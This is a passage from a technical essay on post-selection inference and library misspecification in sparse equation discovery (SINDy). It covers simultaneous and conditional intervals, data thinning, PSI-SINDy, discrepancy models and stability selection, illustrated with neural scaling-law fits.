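In the example with $v$ and $w$, once the test drops $w$, the coefficient on $v$ estimates $\beta_v + 0.8\beta_w$ (if both columns have the same length) instead of $\beta_v$. This sum is the coefficient that fits the noise-free data best when only $v$ is available. The usual interval contains it in 95% of the cases in which the test drops $w$, so the interval is correct if it is meant to cover this sum.

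Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, built their method around this change of target. For a set $M$ of selected terms, they aim at

$$\beta^M=(X_M^{\mathsf T}X_M)^{-1}X_M^{\mathsf T}\mu,$$

where $X_M$ contains the library columns for the selected terms and $\mu$ is what the measurements would be without noise. This is the *best approximation within the selected model*. It exists whether or not the selected terms are the right ones. An omitted term does not have a coefficient of zero under this definition. It has no coefficient at all, exactly like a term that nobody ever considered.

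The same term generally has a different coefficient in each formula that contains it. Berk and colleagues give the example of a gadget that younger people buy less often than older people overall, but more often than older people with the same income. The slope on age is positive in a formula with age alone and negative in one that also includes income. Both slopes are correct, because only the second compares people with the same income. A library of $p$ terms has up to $p\,2^{p-1}$ such coefficients, or 1,024 for the eight-term learning-rate library.

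The bead from the previous section moves at $2x - 0.5x^2$. If the procedure selects only $x$, the best approximation within the selected model has a slope of 0.333. A 95% interval around the fitted slope of 0.323 is valid if the method that produces it captures 0.333 in 95% of experiments. A valid interval can still mislead anyone who thinks it describes how the bead really moves. Berk and colleagues offer this target for equations that describe an association, and they make no claim about the process that generated the data. Of the five claims listed earlier, the interval supports the claim that the formula is a summary, but not the claim that it has the right form.

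### Intervals wide enough for every formula

Berk and colleagues replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger number $K$, chosen so that, with 95% probability, the intervals for every coefficient in every formula from the library are correct at the same time. The guarantee therefore covers whichever of these formulas the researcher picks, even if they ran several algorithms, looked at residual plots, and decided in hindsight to keep only one of two similar terms.

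With 20 uncorrelated terms, the intervals are 54% wider than usual, because each term has the same coefficient in every formula and $K$ is therefore the 3.02 from the opening calculation. Correlation can make $K$ much larger. Berk and colleagues show that, as the number of terms $p$ grows, $K$ can increase as slowly as $\sqrt{\log p}$ or as fast as $\sqrt p$, and *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) puts the upper rate at $0.866\sqrt p$. With 100 terms, $K$ is about 3.5 standard errors if the terms are uncorrelated and up to about 8.7 in the worst case. With eight terms and a well-measured noise level, $K$ is 2.73 if the terms are uncorrelated. It stays below 3.94 whatever their correlations, because 3.94 is the value for Scheffé's older method, which protects every possible combination of the coefficients.

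There is no general formula for $K$, so a program estimates it by simulation. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) describes this method, in which the program simulates noise many times, records the largest ratio of estimate to standard error over all the formulas each time, and takes the 95th percentile of those maxima as $K$. Berk and colleagues say this works for up to about 20 terms, with cruder upper bounds beyond that. A researcher who commits in advance to formulas with only a few terms can take the maximum over those alone, which can make $K$ far smaller.

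*Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) proves that intervals can be valid after any selection whatsoever only if they protect against every formula, even when a researcher reports only one. The proof constructs a selection rule that picks a formula whose interval is wrong. If some interval in the collection fails too often, the interval selected by this rule will too. Few researchers select formulas this way, so the intervals are wider than they need to be for an ordinary selection rule.

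The method also needs an estimate of the noise that does not come from the fit. For networks, retraining with new seeds would provide one. Five repeats, as in the OpenEuroLLM work, estimate the noise so imprecisely that even a single coefficient chosen in advance needs a multiplier of 2.78. The theory also assumes normally distributed errors with equal variance at every point. Training losses may well violate this, since Lourie and colleagues found that careless tuning raises the losses of small networks more than those of large ones.

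People mostly want scaling laws for forecasting. In *Valid confidence intervals for post-model-selection predictors*, Bachoc, Leeb and Pötscher (2014) extended the method to predictions from a selected formula. They note that ordinary intervals can have coverage far below their nominal level. Their own intervals cover the value that the best approximation within the selected model would give at a new point, not the measurement someone would get there. They show that this value is close to the best possible prediction from the selected terms, provided the new point comes from the same distribution as the old ones. A forecast for a network ten times larger than any in the data does not meet that condition.

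### Conditioning on the choice

Lee and colleagues take a different approach. They ask for 95% coverage among just those experiments in which the procedure selects the same terms as it did in the real one. This allows narrower intervals for strong terms, but the researcher must know exactly which data sets would have led to the same selection. For the lasso with a fixed penalty, they worked this out as follows:

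1. The lasso selects a particular set of terms, with particular signs, exactly when the measurements $y$ satisfy a list of linear inequalities, $Ay \le b$. Some of these state that each kept coefficient has its observed sign. The others state that no omitted term is correlated strongly enough with the residuals to enter.
2. The refitted coefficient is a weighted sum of the measurements, $\eta^{\mathsf T}y$. The rest of the data can be written as a remainder that is independent of this sum.
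3. With the remainder held at its observed value, the inequalities reduce to a lower and an upper limit on $\eta^{\mathsf T}y$.
4. Given the selection, the estimate therefore follows a normal distribution cut off at those limits.
5. The 95% interval consists of all coefficient values for which the observed estimate would not fall in the outer 2.5% at either end of the cut-off distribution.

A case with one term shows what this does. Suppose the term is uncorrelated with the others and the lasso keeps it when its estimate is more than two standard errors from zero. The 95% intervals, in standard errors, are:

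| Estimate | Ignoring selection | Given the selection | Given the selection and the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.1 to 4.1 | −0.7 to 3.1 | −34.8 to 3.1 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −0.05 to 4.9 | −0.9 to 4.9 |
| 5.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 |

An estimate of 5 is so far above the cut-off that selection hardly matters. An estimate of 3 would ordinarily be strong evidence of a nonzero coefficient, but it no longer rules out zero once we account for selection. The interval in the first row is so wide because the estimate, 2.1, is very close to the cut-off of 2. If the true coefficient were −20, the estimate would almost never exceed 2, but when it did, it would be just above 2. An estimate of 2.1 that we see only because it exceeded 2 is therefore compatible with a very wide range of negative coefficients.

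The interval is so long here because it conditions on the sign, and dropping that condition brings the lower end back to −0.7. The calculation then has to cover all $2^{|M|}$ possible patterns of signs for the $|M|$ selected terms. This is easy for six terms but infeasible for hundreds, so researchers with large problems tend to use the longer intervals.

The inequalities above apply only to the lasso with a penalty fixed in advance. Most people tune the penalty on the data, for instance by cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the data, scores it on the rest, and repeats this with the parts exchanged. An expert used to have to derive new inequalities for each such variation. Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*, wrote a program called AutoSI that automates this. The user supplies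 the selection procedure as ordinary code. AutoSI runs this code along a line of hypothetical data sets that differ from the real one only in the value of the tested coefficient's estimate, $z$. Every number the code computes is then a ratio of two polynomials in $z$, and the outcome of a comparison between two numbers can change only at a root of a polynomial. AutoSI finds these roots to determine all the ranges of $z$ in which the code would have selected the same terms. The cut-off normal distribution then gives a p-value as before.

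One of their examples is a lasso with its penalty tuned by three-fold cross-validated $R^2$. This leads to polynomials of degree twelve, and earlier exact methods could not handle it. In simulations with 20 useless terms, the AutoSI test rejected at about the intended 5% rate, while the ordinary test rejected far more often. They also tried a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the ordinary p-value by the number of possible selections, here $2^{20}$, or about a million. It rarely gave false alarms, but it also missed more real effects. On subsamples of seven real data sets, AutoSI rejected more often than Bonferroni for every data set. For data on aerofoil noise, AutoSI rejected in 84% of subsamples and Bonferroni in 65%. A version that ran the code only at the observed data, and so conditioned on every intermediate step of the computation, rejected in only 4%.

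AutoSI requires a known noise covariance and deterministic code that uses only arithmetic and comparisons. The learning-rate regression could in principle qualify, since the researcher knows $N$, $D$ and the batch size exactly and the coefficients enter linearly. The standard scaling law cannot, because its fitted exponents make the predictions depend on the data through powers, which are not ratios of polynomials.

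### Splitting the data, or splitting the noise

A much simpler method is to select the formula on one half of the data and compute the intervals on the other half. If the two halves are independent, the ordinary interval formulas apply without correction. The researcher can search the first half as informally as they like, as long as they don't look at the second.

Lee and colleagues compared conditioning on the selection with the other repairs on a medical data set, where the lasso selected four predictors of diabetes progression. The split-sample intervals were $\sqrt2$ times as wide as ordinary ones, because they used half the data. The simultaneous intervals of Berk and colleagues were 1.36 times as wide. Conditioning on the selection gave intervals almost identical to the ordinary ones for the strong predictors. One predictor, a blood measurement labelled S3, appeared significant from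 its ordinary interval but was not significant under any of the three methods.

Splitting the data also makes the selection worse, because the formula is chosen using only half of it. With 40 training runs, a researcher would choose among five-parameter formulas using 20 points, and each half would contain only a few of the expensive large networks that matter most for a forecast. The two halves may also not be independent. When Katsuoka and colleagues simulated noise that was correlated between neighbouring observations and assigned alternate observations to the second half, the split-sample test no longer kept its error rate at 5%. The shared seed of the OpenEuroLLM runs would likewise affect both halves.

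For measurements of a moving system there is a further difficulty, because the early part of a path may cover different states from the late part. *Data thinning*, which Anna Neufeld and colleagues described in 2024, avoids this by splitting the noise in each measurement and leaving the set of measurements whole. Suppose a measurement $x$ has normal noise of known variance $\sigma^2$. Draw a random number $g$ with the same variance and mean zero, and form

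$$V_1=x+g,\qquad V_2=x-g.$$

Both copies have the right mean and twice the original noise variance. Their covariance is $\sigma^2-\sigma^2=0$, so, for normal variables, they are independent. A loss of 3.500 might become 3.502 and 3.498, and the researcher could use one to choose the formula and the other to test it. Averaging the two gives back the original measurement, so no information is lost overall, though each step works with noisier data. Independence depends on knowing $\sigma$. If the random number has a different variance $\tau^2$, the covariance is $\sigma^2-\tau^2$ and the copies are no longer independent.

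### One trajectory, four views

In October 2026 researchers at RIKEN and Nagoya University applied thinning to the weak form of SINDy. Islam, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *PSI-SINDy*, point out that selection is only one of three problems there. The library columns come from noisy measurements too, so the columns themselves contain errors. And because both sides of the regression come from the same measurements, the errors on the two sides are related. Their method divides one trajectory into four independent views:

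| View | Job |
|---|---|
| $V_1$ | Select the terms, including any tuning of the threshold |
| $V_2$ | Supply the left-hand side of the regression for the test |
| $V_3$ | Supply the library columns |
| $V_4$ | Supply an independent second estimate of the same columns |

With equal shares, the noise in each view has twice the standard deviation of the noise in the original data. Squaring and cubing noisy values adds an average error, which the method cancels by replacing $x^2$ with $x^2-s^2$ and $x^3$ with $x^3-3s^2x$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the view. The random part of the error remains.

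The fourth view deals with most of what is left. In a regression on a single column $w$, least squares divides $\sum w y$ by $\sum w^2$. Random errors in $w$ inflate the sum of squares and so pull the coefficient towards zero. If $z$ is an independent estimate of the same column, the ratio

$$\hat c=\frac{\sum z\,y}{\sum z\,w}$$

avoids this, because the errors in $z$ and $w$ average out in the product. Statisticians call $z$ an *instrument*. With several selected terms, the method first adjusts these quantities for the other terms.

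Given the noisy columns in $V_3$ and $V_4$, the test is exact for samples of any size. But the coefficient it tests is defined by those noisy columns, so it differs slightly from the coefficient of interest, which gives the best approximation within the selected model for the noise-free trajectory. Islam and colleagues estimate the typical size of this gap by simulation. They smooth the data into a trial trajectory, generate new versions of $V_3$ and $V_4$ around it, and measure how much the coefficient changes. They then combine the two uncertainties as $\hat s=\sqrt{e^2+\hat t^2}$, where $e$ is the standard error of the exact test and $\hat t$ is the estimated size of the gap. The interval for the coefficient of interest is valid only in the limit of densely spaced measurements.

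The main simulations of PSI-SINDy used the law $\dot x=-0.25-0.35x$, noise of 0.06 and the library $1,x,x^2,x^3$. There were 5,000 data sets at each of four lengths, from 200 to 3,200 measurements. The results below cover the data sets in which the procedure wrongly selected $x^2$. A nominal 5% test should reject that coefficient's true value, zero, 5% of the time. PSI-SINDy rejected it 4.41–5.39% of the time, while a naive version that used the same view for selection and for the left-hand side of the test rejected it 7.36–8.69% of the time.

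That difference is small because the selection rule was lenient, letting the false term through in about 68% of the data sets. If the estimates that fail the test are all among those that survive selection, a 5% error rate becomes $5/0.68$, or about 7.4%, among the selected cases, close to what the naive version produced. By the same reasoning, a rule that let the false term through only 10% of the time would give an error rate of 50% among the cases it selected.

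Islam and colleagues also compared their method with bootstraps, which most SINDy users and most researchers who fit scaling laws rely on. They took 1,382 data sets of 800 measurements in which their procedure had selected $x^2$, a term absent from the true law, and tested whether its true coefficient was zero.

| Method | False rejections (nominal 5%) | Median width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| PSI-SINDy | 4.70% | 0.191 |
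| Ensemble of refits, long smoothing window | 8.10% | 0.168 |
| Ensemble of refits, five-point window | 0% | 2.957 |
| Residual bootstrap, selected terms fixed | 20.48% | 0.168 |

The ensembles refit the whole library to resampled data, and their error rate depended heavily on how the researchers had smoothed the measurements beforehand. The residual bootstrap keeps the selected terms and reshuffles only the residuals, so it treats the formula as given, as do the scaling-law bootstraps described earlier. But the 20.48% figure should not be applied to those bootstraps, because Islam and colleagues adapted the rival methods themselves and part of the error comes from noisy library columns, which scaling data do not have. In another setting, with 200 measurements and twice the noise, the long-window ensemble rejected 5.00% of the time and had narrower intervals than PSI-SINDy.

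PSI-SINDy detects a real term more often than a Bonferroni correction in some settings and less often in others. When the true law contained $0.16x^2$, PSI-SINDy detected the difference from a law without $x^2$ in 65% of the data sets in which it selected the term, compared with 47% for Bonferroni. With a stricter selection threshold and a true coefficient of 0.10, the rates were 47% for PSI-SINDy and 93% for Bonferroni.

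Good coverage is no evidence that the selected law has the right terms, because each interval refers only to the best approximation possible with the selected terms. When the true law contained $x^4$ and the library had 20 candidate terms, the better of two selection procedures found exactly the right terms in only 45% of data sets of 800 measurements. Yet when it selected $x^4$, the intervals for that coefficient had 94.5% coverage. Larger libraries can also widen the intervals. In a separate study with a cruder procedure that kept nearly every term, the median width of the interval for the $x^2$ coefficient rose from 0.305 with a library of four terms to 18.3 with ten.

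The method broke down when its assumptions failed badly, as with the law $\dot x=-2\sin x$, which no polynomial library contains. There, the test on $x^2$ rejected the true best-approximation coefficient 12.18% of the time. The exact test for the coefficient defined by the noisy columns still rejected only 5.15% of the time, but the formula for the gap between the two coefficients was much less accurate than in the main simulations. A missing sine term does not always cause this failure. When the true law was a quadratic plus the small term $0.05\sin 2x$, the intervals for the slope had 94.5–95.7% coverage.

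Correlated noise did more harm. Islam and colleagues simulated voltage discharge curves based on eight real supercapacitors. Average coverage was 95.23% with independent noise and 81.86% with noise that was correlated over time, even though they gave the method the correct noise level. When the method estimated the noise level from the correlated data, its estimates were only 59–72% of the true value, and coverage fell to 66.01%. Both failures follow from the covariance formula for thinning, because the four views are independent only if the added random numbers match the real noise in size and correlation.

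The guarantee for the best-approximation coefficient applies only to a system with one measured variable, a fixed library of polynomials, and independent normal noise of known variance. In tests on systems with several variables, coverage was often close to 95% but fell to 85.82% for one term in a pendulum's equation.

Two views would be enough for regressions on network size and data size, because the library columns are known exactly. The noise level is harder to estimate. Five training runs with different seeds determine a standard deviation only to within about a third, and when Islam and colleagues gave their method half the true noise level, one test rejected 15.51% of the time.

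### Attempts that nobody recorded

These methods differ in how much undocumented searching a researcher can do without invalidating the results. Simultaneous intervals remain valid after any amount of searching within the library, and sample splitting remains valid after any amount within the first half of the data. Methods that condition on the selection are valid only if there was no undocumented searching. AutoSI conditions on what the supplied code would have done with other data. If a researcher ran three versions of the code and kept the one with the most pleasing result, that version is not the real selection procedure and the p-value is wrong. PSI-SINDy has the same weakness if a researcher sees the test results and then changes the threshold.

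Simultaneous intervals also fail if the researcher changes the library after seeing the data. The OpenEuroLLM team chose logarithms because the plots looked straight, and would presumably have chosen other terms if the plots had curved. $K$ would have to account for every term the team might have used, and nobody can list those afterwards.

The effect can be large even when each analysis is careful. Suppose a researcher tries five libraries, each with 20 independent noise terms, applies the proper threshold of 3.02 every time, and publishes only the library that gave a result. The chance that at least one library yields a false discovery is $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. The right threshold for all 100 terms would have been 3.47, but a reader who sees only one library of 20 terms cannot know that.

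Berk and colleagues say that correcting for one particular selection procedure requires, at a minimum, an algorithm that is specified in advance, covers every eventuality, and is followed strictly with no later improvements. They doubt this happens much outside well-run clinical trials. Automated formula searches could come closer to meeting this standard than people do, since a program can log every expression it tries, but the log won't include earlier searches that someone abandoned.

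New data are the surest protection against unrecorded attempts. If a group publishes its formula before training new networks with new seeds, those runs cannot have influenced the choice, however many formulas the group tried. Ordinary intervals computed from the new runs alone then need no correction for selection, but there must be enough runs to estimate every coefficient. A single large training run, like the one that Marin forecast in advance, can test a prediction but cannot give an error bar for an exponent.

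## When the right term is missing from the library

A search can return only combinations of the terms in its library. *Library misspecification* means that no such combination equals the process that produced the data. The search still returns a formula, and the methods of the previous section can often put a valid interval around each coefficient, because the intervals are for the best approximation the selected terms allow. With more data, the coefficients settle on that approximation. That approximation depends on where the researcher took the measurements, so its coefficients are not constants of the system.

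### Fitting a cubic to a sine

Suppose a quantity equals $\sin x$ and the library contains only $x$ and $x^3$. A researcher who measures evenly between $-a$ and $a$ will, with enough data, get the coefficients that minimise

$$\int_{-a}^{a}(\sin x-c_1x-c_3x^3)^2\,dx.$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $c_1$ and $c_3$ to zero gives two equations:

$$\frac{a^3}{3}c_1+\frac{a^5}{5}c_3=\sin a-a\cos a,$$

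$$\frac{a^5}{5}c_1+\frac{a^7}{7}c_3=3(a^2-2)\sin a-a(a^2-6)\cos a.$$

For $a=1$ the right-hand sides are 0.3012 and 0.1771, and the solution is $0.998x-0.158x^3$. For $a=\pi$ they are 3.142 and 12.157, and the solution is $0.857x-0.093x^3$.

With 100 measurements and noise of 0.1, the 95% interval for $c_1$ runs from 0.913 to 1.083 on the narrow range and from 0.830 to 0.884 on the wide one. With 10,000 measurements, the intervals shrink to 0.990–1.007 and 0.854–0.860. Each interval is correct for the best-fit value of $c_1$ on its own range. The best fit also depends on how the points are spaced. If the researcher puts half of the points between −1 and 1 and spreads the rest over the whole wide range, the best fit becomes $0.896x-0.099x^3$.

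| $x$ | $\sin x$ | Error of the fit on [−1, 1] | Error of the fit on [−π, π] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.479 | −0.0001 | −0.063 |
| 1 | 0.841 | −0.001 | −0.078 |
| 2 | 0.909 | −0.174 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.141 | −1.40 | −0.092 |
| 4 | −0.757 | −5.34 | −1.79 |
| 5 | −0.959 | −13.8 | −6.43 |

The narrow fit is almost perfect within its range, and the wide fit still explains 99.1% of the variance within its own. Neither score reveals the errors further out, where the cubic term dominates.

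Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, describe the general case by splitting each measurement into three parts:

$$y=\beta^{\mathsf T}x+\eta(x)+\varepsilon.$$

The first part is the best approximation, $\eta$ is the systematic error that remains, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If the measurement positions are random, $\eta$ makes the coefficients vary from one data set to the next even without noise. In the sine example, $c_1$ would have a standard deviation of about 0.01 across data sets of 100 noise-free measurements at random positions on the wide range.

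Ordinary standard errors don't account for this effect and can be too small or too large. In a regression on 505 Los Angeles census tracts, Buja and colleagues found that the coefficient for industrial land use was 2.8 standard errors from zero by the ordinary formula and 1.5 by a formula that allows for misspecification. A bootstrap that resamples whole observations gives nearly the same answer as the second formula. The OpenEuroLLM bootstrap also resamples whole observations, in this case training runs, but its results apply only to the best approximation for the mix of runs that the team chose.

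### A pendulum without a sine

Basiri and Nicholson (2026), in *AutoSINDY*, ran a similar experiment on a simulated pendulum with acceleration $-5\sin x-0.25v$, where $x$ is the angle in radians and $v$ the angular velocity. The training data covered angles from −1.88 to 2.70. With a polynomial library, SINDy selected a cubic law that explained 99.9% of the variance in the rates of change on a new swing. But for a pendulum released from 3.04 radians, almost upright, the cubic law predicted an angle that grew without bound.

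The wide sine fit shows how this can happen. The expression $0.857x-0.093x^3$ is positive up to 3.03 radians, so it pulls the pendulum back. Beyond that angle it is negative and pushes the pendulum outwards with a rapidly growing force. Lowering the threshold kept an $x^5$ term in the law, which prevented the runaway, but the simulation was still less accurate when started from 3.04 radians than from the smaller angle. With $\sin x$ in the library, SINDy found $-5.01\sin x-0.252v$, which matched the true motion from both starting points.

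The main comparison in the same work covers six systems, with noise of up to 20% of each variable's spread. The standard SINDy library there contained polynomials up to degree three, sines and cosines of single variables, and products of the two kinds, or 50 terms for a system with two variables. Basiri and Nicholson attribute SINDy's failures to having too many correlated terms in the library and to missing a term the system requires. For a simple damped oscillator, whose equations use 3 arithmetic operations, SINDy's median answer used 92. Their "Complex Lorenz" system adds a multiple of $y\sin(x+z)$ to the Lorenz equations, and no combination of terms in the library equals it. SINDy passed their recovery test in 70.6% of runs on this system, with a median of 46 operations, compared with 15 in the true equations.

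That result is weaker evidence about absent terms than it seems. A run passes the test if its equations explain more than 99% of the variance in the rates of change on a new path, even if the terms are wrong. The cubic fitted to the sine on the wide range would pass on that range. SINDy also passed in every Complex Lorenz run with noise of up to 3% and in none with 10% or 20%, so its failures depended on the noise level. On noise-free data, a purely polynomial library explained 99.4% of the variance, as much as Basiri and Nicholson's own method, AutoSINDy.

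AutoSINDy passed in 90.0% of runs, with a median of 13 operations. The ordinary Lorenz equations, with a fitted coefficient on every term and no sine, also have 13 operations, so AutoSINDy's typical answer probably lacked the sine too. The weak form of SINDy had the same median with the standard library, so a missing term need not lead to a long formula.

A formula can also lack the right terms when the library contains them. Feng, Mangan and Jayadharan (2026), in *Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning*, simulated one prey species and two predators, with prey numbers following

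$$\dot x_1=x_1\,(0.2-0.118x_1-0.1x_2-0.2x_3).$$

SINDy returned $0.119x_1^3-0.273x_1^2x_3$. The true equation, when multiplied out, has four terms, all of which were in the library. SINDy selected none of them because the two false terms were strongly correlated with them over the measured path. A reader can't tell from the selected formula alone whether the library lacked the right terms or SINDy failed to select them.

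### Missing variables

A library can also lack a variable. A weight on a frictionless spring passes each position at the same speed in both directions, so its average velocity at every position is zero. If a researcher records only position and regresses velocity on functions of position, the best fit is zero however many functions the library has. The researcher can recover the law, that acceleration is a negative multiple of position, only by including velocity as a second variable.

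*SPIRAL-PO* (2026) explains that two paths can pass through the same observed state with different hidden states, so what happens next depends on history. *A joint optimization approach to identifying sparse dynamics* (2025) gives the example of the Lorenz system with its third coordinate unmeasured. The path in the other two coordinates crosses itself, but equations for their rates of change that use only those two coordinates allow just one direction of motion at each point.

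In a scaling fit, the hidden variable may be any part of the training recipe that varies but isn't in the formula. Batch size was the hidden variable in the OpenEuroLLM learning-rate fits, where the exponent on the amount of data changed sign depending on whether batch size was held fixed.

Adding functions to the library does not make up for a missing variable and can make the results worse. In *Identification of Moment Equations via Data-Driven Approaches in Nonlinear Schrödinger Models*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) simulated a wave and applied SINDy to four summary quantities: its mean-square width, the rate of change $V$ of that width, and two kinds of energy, $K$ and $J$. Theory gives an equation for the total energy, $d(K+J)/dt=-0.5V$, but none for $K$ or $J$ alone in terms of these four quantities.

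With a linear library, SINDy returned $-0.569V$ for $K$ and $0.069V$ for $J$. Both equations were wrong, but their sum, $-0.5V$, was correct. When Yang and colleagues added squares and products to the library, the coefficient of $V$ in the sum changed to $-0.174$ and three small spurious terms appeared. The predicted total energy still matched the simulation, so checking it would not have revealed that the equation was now wrong. For another starting wave, the solution to the larger library's equations went to infinity in finite time.

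### Signs of a missing term

Patterns in the residuals are the most direct evidence of a missing term. In the wide sine fit, the noise-free residual changes sign five times across the range, more regularly than independent noise would. The OpenEuroLLM residuals under the standard scaling law also show a pattern. Least squares makes the systematic error $\eta$ uncorrelated with every term in the fit, so the researcher has to plot residuals against the underlying variables or test terms that are not in the formula.

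The pattern must also be large enough to detect. Suppose the noise is 0.1 and we test for an added $x^5$ term at the 5% level. About 20 measurements would then give an 80% chance of detecting the error of the wide sine fit, while the narrow fit would require about 800,000. Good residuals are therefore evidence only that the formula is adequate for the range, noise and sample size used.

Another sign is a coefficient that changes when the researcher refits the formula to different parts of the data. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) proposes calling a formula misspecified if its coefficients depend on where the observations fall. With 100 measurements each, the two sine intervals for $c_1$ already don't overlap. Kaplan's scaling-law exponent, for example, held only for small models. Estimates from this check are less precise because each part of the data has fewer points and a narrower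 range in which to tell the terms apart.

Many terms of opposing sign are a weaker clue that the library lacks the right term. For one of the predators, whose true equation is $-0.1x_3+0.4x_1x_3$, Feng and colleagues got a formula that included $6.136x_1^2-2.02x_1^3-1.441x_1^2x_3$. Large terms that nearly cancel on the training data may not cancel elsewhere. But the library did contain $x_1x_3$, the term missing from the formula, so cancellation can come from correlated terms as well as absent ones. A correct formula can also have terms of opposing sign, as the series for a sine does.

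### Remedies and what they cost

A larger library might include the missing term, but it also makes the terms harder to tell apart. In Basiri and Nicholson's example of a Duffing oscillator, which has a cubic restoring force, the training data covered only positions from 0.69 to 1.32. From noise-free data, SINDy found exactly the right terms with a polynomial library, but it found the wrong equations after they added sines and cosines.

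More varied data can offset this drawback. Yang and colleagues also studied a pair of summary quantities, $x$ and $v$, that behave like a weight on a spring. Using a single starting wave, SINDy typically failed once the library included cubic terms. On a single path $x^2+v^2$ is constant, so $x^3+xv^2$ is proportional to $x$ and SINDy cannot use the data to tell the two apart. Adding a second starting wave with a different amplitude removed this proportionality, and SINDy then found the right equations with libraries up to degree 16. For networks, getting such varied data requires more training runs.

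When a variable is hidden, researchers can sometimes use a derivative of the measured variable instead. *Observable-Reduction-Guided Sparse Regression for Partially Observed Active-Quiescent Systems* (2026) eliminates the hidden states algebraically, then fits the second derivative of the observed quantity. In *SINDy vs Hard Nonlinearities and Hidden Dynamics*, Raffa Ugolini, Breschi and colleagues (2024) found that adding velocity raised the explained variance from 76% to 94% for a machine that places components on circuit boards. The same step reduced it to zero for two connected water tanks, where a pump fed the upper tank and they knew only the level of the lower one.

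For the tanks, the researchers had to assume a physical equation for the level in the upper tank, simulate it, and add the result to the library. This halved the prediction error on the level sensor, from 1.09 to 0.55 volts, but the hidden part of the law came from the researchers rather than the data. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) instead lets its program add invented variables with simple equations of their own, and warns that any interpretation of these variables needs separate validation.

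A *discrepancy model* keeps a known law and fits only what that law leaves out. If the known law predicts a rate of change $f(x)$, the researcher subtracts $f(x)$ from the measured rate and searches for a formula for the remainder. *Discrepancy Modeling Framework* (Ebers, Steele and Kutz, 2023) tested this on an oscillator whose assumed equation lacked a term of $0.01x^3$. On noise-free data, SINDy recovered the missing term and the prediction error disappeared. SINDy failed when it was used to model the gap between the predicted and actual positions instead, because that gap builds up over time and need not have a short formula.

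Discrepancy modelling requires a good starting law and a remainder that can be distinguished from the noise. With 10% noise, SINDy still improved the predictions, but its correction was no longer a short formula. In *Automatic Differentiation to Simultaneously Identify Nonlinear Dynamics and Extract Noise Probability Distributions* (2020), Kaheman, Brunton and Kutz estimate the noise and the law together, which helps to separate them. They also apply this to discrepancy models. Discrepancy models suit falling objects with air drag, because the law of gravity is known and the drag is not.

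Modelling the remainder requires its own library, which can also be misspecified. *Cheap2Rich* (2026), which looks for physics missing from a model of a rotating detonation engine, uses a library tailored to the engine and raises the threshold until two to eight terms remain. Because this procedure forces the equation to be short, its length is not evidence that the missing physics is simple. The learned correction to the standard scaling law in *Meta Models* also works like a discrepancy model, but it gives no formula for what the law leaves out.

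AutoSINDy chooses the library automatically. It runs symbolic regression on small random subsets of the data and splits the resulting formulas into terms. It then goes through the terms from simplest to most complex and drops any that correlate too strongly with one already accepted. The weak form of SINDy selects from the remaining terms. Across all six systems, AutoSINDy passed the recovery test in 89.7% of runs, compared with 45.0% for the best established method.

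AutoSINDy took about 37 times as long as standard SINDy, but that was only 24 seconds. Its preference for simple terms is a more serious problem. One test system had a damping term $v\cos x$, which is almost proportional to $v$ when the swings are small. AutoSINDy's formula contained plain $v$ instead in 118 of 160 runs, and 117 of those still passed the recovery test. Error bars that assume a fixed library also don't apply, because the library comes from the data.

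### Approximations that work

Researchers may only need a good approximation, and in several of these experiments a misspecified formula provided one. Flow in the water tanks depends on the square root of the water level, yet Raffa Ugolini and colleagues got slightly smaller errors from polynomials than from a library that included square roots. Yang and colleagues used data up to time 20 to fit linear equations to a wave system with no known closed set of equations, and the predictions stayed close to the simulation until time 100. The quantities oscillate, so their later values probably stayed mostly within the range of the training data.

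This defence depends on the new cases resembling the old ones. Raffa Ugolini and colleagues also modelled an oscillator whose restoring force depends on its past motion. In two of their three tests, where the forces mixed many frequencies or swept through them, a formula with a false extra term had smaller errors than one with the right structure. In the third, where the forcing was slow, the formula with the right structure had the smaller error and better reproduced the dependence on past motion. A team that ran only the first two tests would have chosen the false formula and had no reason to doubt it.

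A formula's coefficients are harder to defend when the formula is only an approximation. *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014) accepts that scepticism about such coefficients is justified unless someone can explain what they mean. They can be interpreted as giving the best approximation under a stated set of conditions, but those conditions are then part of the result. Even the best approximation can be hard to estimate from noisy measurements, as Islam and colleagues found when their polynomial library lacked a sine term.

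If the assumed form is wrong, a fitted scaling exponent also depends on which model sizes were trained. Two groups could train the same architecture on the same text, one using mostly small models and the other using evenly spread sizes, and publish exponents whose error bars do not overlap. Each group could correctly report the best fit to its own runs, but neither exponent would hold at every size.

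## Stability selection: whether resampled data return the same terms

A researcher who cannot afford to repeat an experiment can still repeat the selection on parts of the data. If a term enters the formula only when a few particular measurements are present, it is probably an accident of those measurements. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned this idea into a procedure that works with any selector, and mostly used it with the lasso:

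1. Draw half of the data points at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selector on this half over a range of penalties, and record which terms it keeps at each penalty.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. For each term and each penalty, calculate the share of half-samples in which the selector kept the term.
5. Retain every term whose share reaches a threshold $\pi$ at some penalty. They recommend a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9.

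One test of stability selection used 115 samples of a bacterium to look for genes whose activity predicts vitamin production. Shuffling the measurements of all but 6 of the 4,088 genes across the samples created terms known to be false. A single lasso with a cross-validated penalty included 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled.

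### The bound on false selections

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proved a limit on the expected number $V$ of false terms that the procedure retains:

$$E(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of terms in the library, and $q$ is the average number of terms the selector keeps from a half-sample, counting every term it keeps at any penalty in the range. With $p=50$, $q=5$ and $\pi=0.9$, the limit is $25/(0.8\times50)=0.625$ false terms.

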